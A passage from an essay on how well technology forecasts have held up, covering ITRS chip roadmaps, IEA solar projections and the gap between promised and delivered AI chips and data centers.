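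Engineers then lowered the limit to about 34 nanometers by putting water, which has a refractive index of 1.44, between the lens and the wafer. They printed even finer patterns by exposing every second line first and the lines between them in a separate exposure. These methods carried optical lithography well past 45 nanometers, so warnings of its end were false alarms. The expert's forecast is harder to score because it allowed for an invention. A forecast with that condition can hardly be wrong, but it does little to help predict a stall.

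The lithography chapter of the roadmap's 2003 edition listed EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, as one option for the 45-nanometer generation. The edition's main tables dated that generation to 2010. Chipmakers first used EUV in volume production in 2019, partly because it took years to build a bright enough light source. They kept shrinking transistors in the meantime, but the extra exposures this required made each generation more expensive.

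Larger wafers failed for economic reasons. A 450-millimeter wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimeter one, so it would have lowered the cost of each chip. Intel, Samsung and TSMC said in 2008 that they wanted the industry to be ready for a pilot line by 2012. But equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every machine for only a few customers, and ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, suspended its work on the project in 2013.

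The last ITRS was more cautious. It forecast that traditional transistor shrinking would become uneconomic in 2021, according to HPCwire, but that Moore's law would continue by other means. So far this looks about right. Chips have kept getting denser, but more slowly, and the names of new generations no longer describe the size of any part of the transistor.

### The forecaster that expected solar to level off

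The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries, made the opposite error. Its yearly *World Energy Outlook* includes a main scenario based on policies that governments have adopted or announced. Many readers use this scenario as a forecast, although the IEA doesn't call it one.

A review of every edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but even its most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar power (pv magazine, *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*, 2025). The table compares three of the IEA's projections with what happened.

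| Publication | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook* 2010 | 180 gigawatts of solar worldwide by 2024 | Reached around the start of 2015 |
| *World Energy Outlook* 2018 | Yearly solar additions decline from about 100 gigawatts until 2035 | About 450 gigawatts added in 2023 |
| Market update, May 2020 | About 195 gigawatts of new renewables in 2021 | About 295 gigawatts |

The 2018 projection comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA made the 2020 projection early in the pandemic, and Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency raised the figure by nearly 40% within a year.

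Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the projections were repeatedly too low. Each edition started from the latest figures, then assumed that yearly additions would stay roughly constant. Solar additions grew about 28% a year between 2017 and 2023. At that rate, a projection of constant additions is 22% too low after one year and 71% too low after five. Updating the starting point every year therefore made the projections look reasonable for the next few months but left the larger error in later years.

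The IEA has since raised its forecast of renewables growth by 76% in two years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (2022). Its 2024 outlook had solar generation quadrupling by 2030, according to Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024). Wall Street analysts have made a similar error with AI capital spending, repeatedly expecting growth to slow sharply and then raising their forecasts.

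### Why the same errors kept returning

The ITRS forecasts for clock speed were too high partly because they were targets. Chipmakers wanted suppliers to prepare for the next step, and a lower target might have led suppliers to invest less. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) attributes such optimism to counting on solutions long before anyone had developed them, and to overlooking important limits. Past success also made cautious forecasts seem unwise. The forum analysis quotes Robert Dennard, whose scaling rules had guided chip design since 1974, as saying that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

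Roadmap targets can also be too low. The 1994 NTRS projected that circuit dimensions would shrink by 30% every three years, but companies achieved this in about two, perhaps because each tried to beat the published date. A forecaster's past bias therefore only roughly indicates how its next forecast will err.

Both the ITRS and the IEA published new forecasts without prominently reporting how accurate the old ones had been, which made repeated errors easy to miss. Some readers treated the forecasts as facts. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the source note for a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, lists ITRS forecasts for 2001 to 2016 as "data". The chart showed clock speeds rising smoothly for another decade.

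A narrow scope caused other errors. The ITRS covered manufacturing in great detail but left out demand and finance, which made it too optimistic, since it couldn't make equipment companies pay for larger wafers. Its processor forecasts also missed the shift to graphics chips, so the end of clock-speed growth looked more serious for computing than it was. IRDS (2023) credits that shift with returning computing performance to its historical trend after processors reached their power limit.

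Gargini, who chaired the ITRS, argues that the roadmap helped remove several red brick walls by getting people to work on them early. If so, some of its warnings look like false alarms only because people acted on them and prevented the stall. This is plausible for the new insulating materials that reduced leakage in transistors, since the 2001 edition said chipmakers might need them by about 2005 and Intel introduced them in 2007. But Intel and others had begun that research in the mid-1990s, so it is hard to tell how much the roadmap contributed.

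### Promised and delivered AI capacity

AI has no equivalent of the ITRS. Its roadmaps are mostly announcements from companies that want customers, investors or power contracts, and they rarely mark which promises depend on unsolved problems. The table compares some prominent promises with what the companies delivered.

| Project | Promise | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | Shipments during 2024 | First shipments in late 2024, but a design flaw delayed large volumes by about a quarter |
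| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 2026 |
| Intel Falcon Shores | 2024, later 2025 | Cancelled as a product in January 2025 |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site | 2025 | First part opened by October 2025 |
| OpenAI's Abilene campus, all eight buildings | Mid-2026 | About November 2026 |
| xAI's Colossus 2 | 1.5 gigawatts in April 2026 | 946 megawatts of IT power in September 2026 |

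Three of the seven projects were on time, three were late and one never reached customers. Colossus 2 missed Elon Musk's 1.5-gigawatt target even if that target included cooling and other overheads, because counting those would bring the delivered figure to perhaps 1.2 gigawatts. These are famous projects with committed funding, so the success rate for all announced data centers is probably lower.

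Delivery dates are becoming easier to check. Epoch AI now uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Promised dates are harder to track because companies revise them and change what they count. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending by 2030. The periods differ, so outsiders can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI lowered its plans.

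A company can also meet its release date by delivering less than it promised. Nvidia is reportedly considering cutting Rubin Ultra's memory by a third. If it does so and still releases the chip in 2027 as planned, a record of release dates will not show the shortfall. Nor will it show whether customers have buildings and power ready for the chips. A useful score would compare the computing power in operation with the amount first promised publicly.

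As with data centers, a one-off delay to a chip doesn't lower the growth rate for good, but a longer interval between generations does:

yearly growth = gain per generation^(12 / months between generations)

If each generation doubles performance, lengthening the interval between generations from 12 months to 16 is a stall, because it cuts growth from twofold to about 1.7-fold a year.

### Slipped milestones and red flags as warning signs

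Most of the ITRS's slipped milestones did not lead to a stall.

| Slipped milestone | What followed |
|---|---|
| Lowest voltage: 0.3 volts by 2014 in the 1999 edition, 0.4 volts by 2016 in the 2001 edition | Clock-speed plateau in 2004 |
| New insulating materials: expected about 2005, arrived in 2007 | Density kept rising |
| Three-dimensional transistors: expected about 2007, arrived around 2012 | Density kept rising |
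| EUV: an option for 2010, arrived in 2019 | Density kept rising, at greater cost |
| 450-millimeter wafers: expected 2011 to 2013, never arrived | Density kept rising |

Of the five milestones, only the voltage target's delay was followed by a stall, about three years later. The target slipped by only two years, no longer than the insulating materials did. Its delay mattered more because designers had no other way to raise clock speeds that much without overheating the chip, whereas they could replace EUV with extra exposures and do without larger wafers. Five milestones from one industry are too few to estimate reliably how often delays precede stalls, but they suggest that the length of a delay is a poor measure of how serious it is.

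Red flags have a mixed record. The warnings about optical lithography were false alarms. The Red Brick Wall was a false alarm for density, but its dates of 2003 to 2005 matched the end of clock-speed growth, and leakage was part of both problems. The forecast that shrinking would become uneconomic in 2021 was roughly right about transistor dimensions and gave about five years' notice. These flags were better guides to which problems needed work than to which trends would stall.

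The IEA's projections were a much less reliable warning. For well over a decade, almost every edition implied that solar growth was about to level off, but installations kept rising. A forecast of a slowdown deserves less weight when the same forecaster has made it every year, unless the new forecast identifies a limit that the earlier ones did not.
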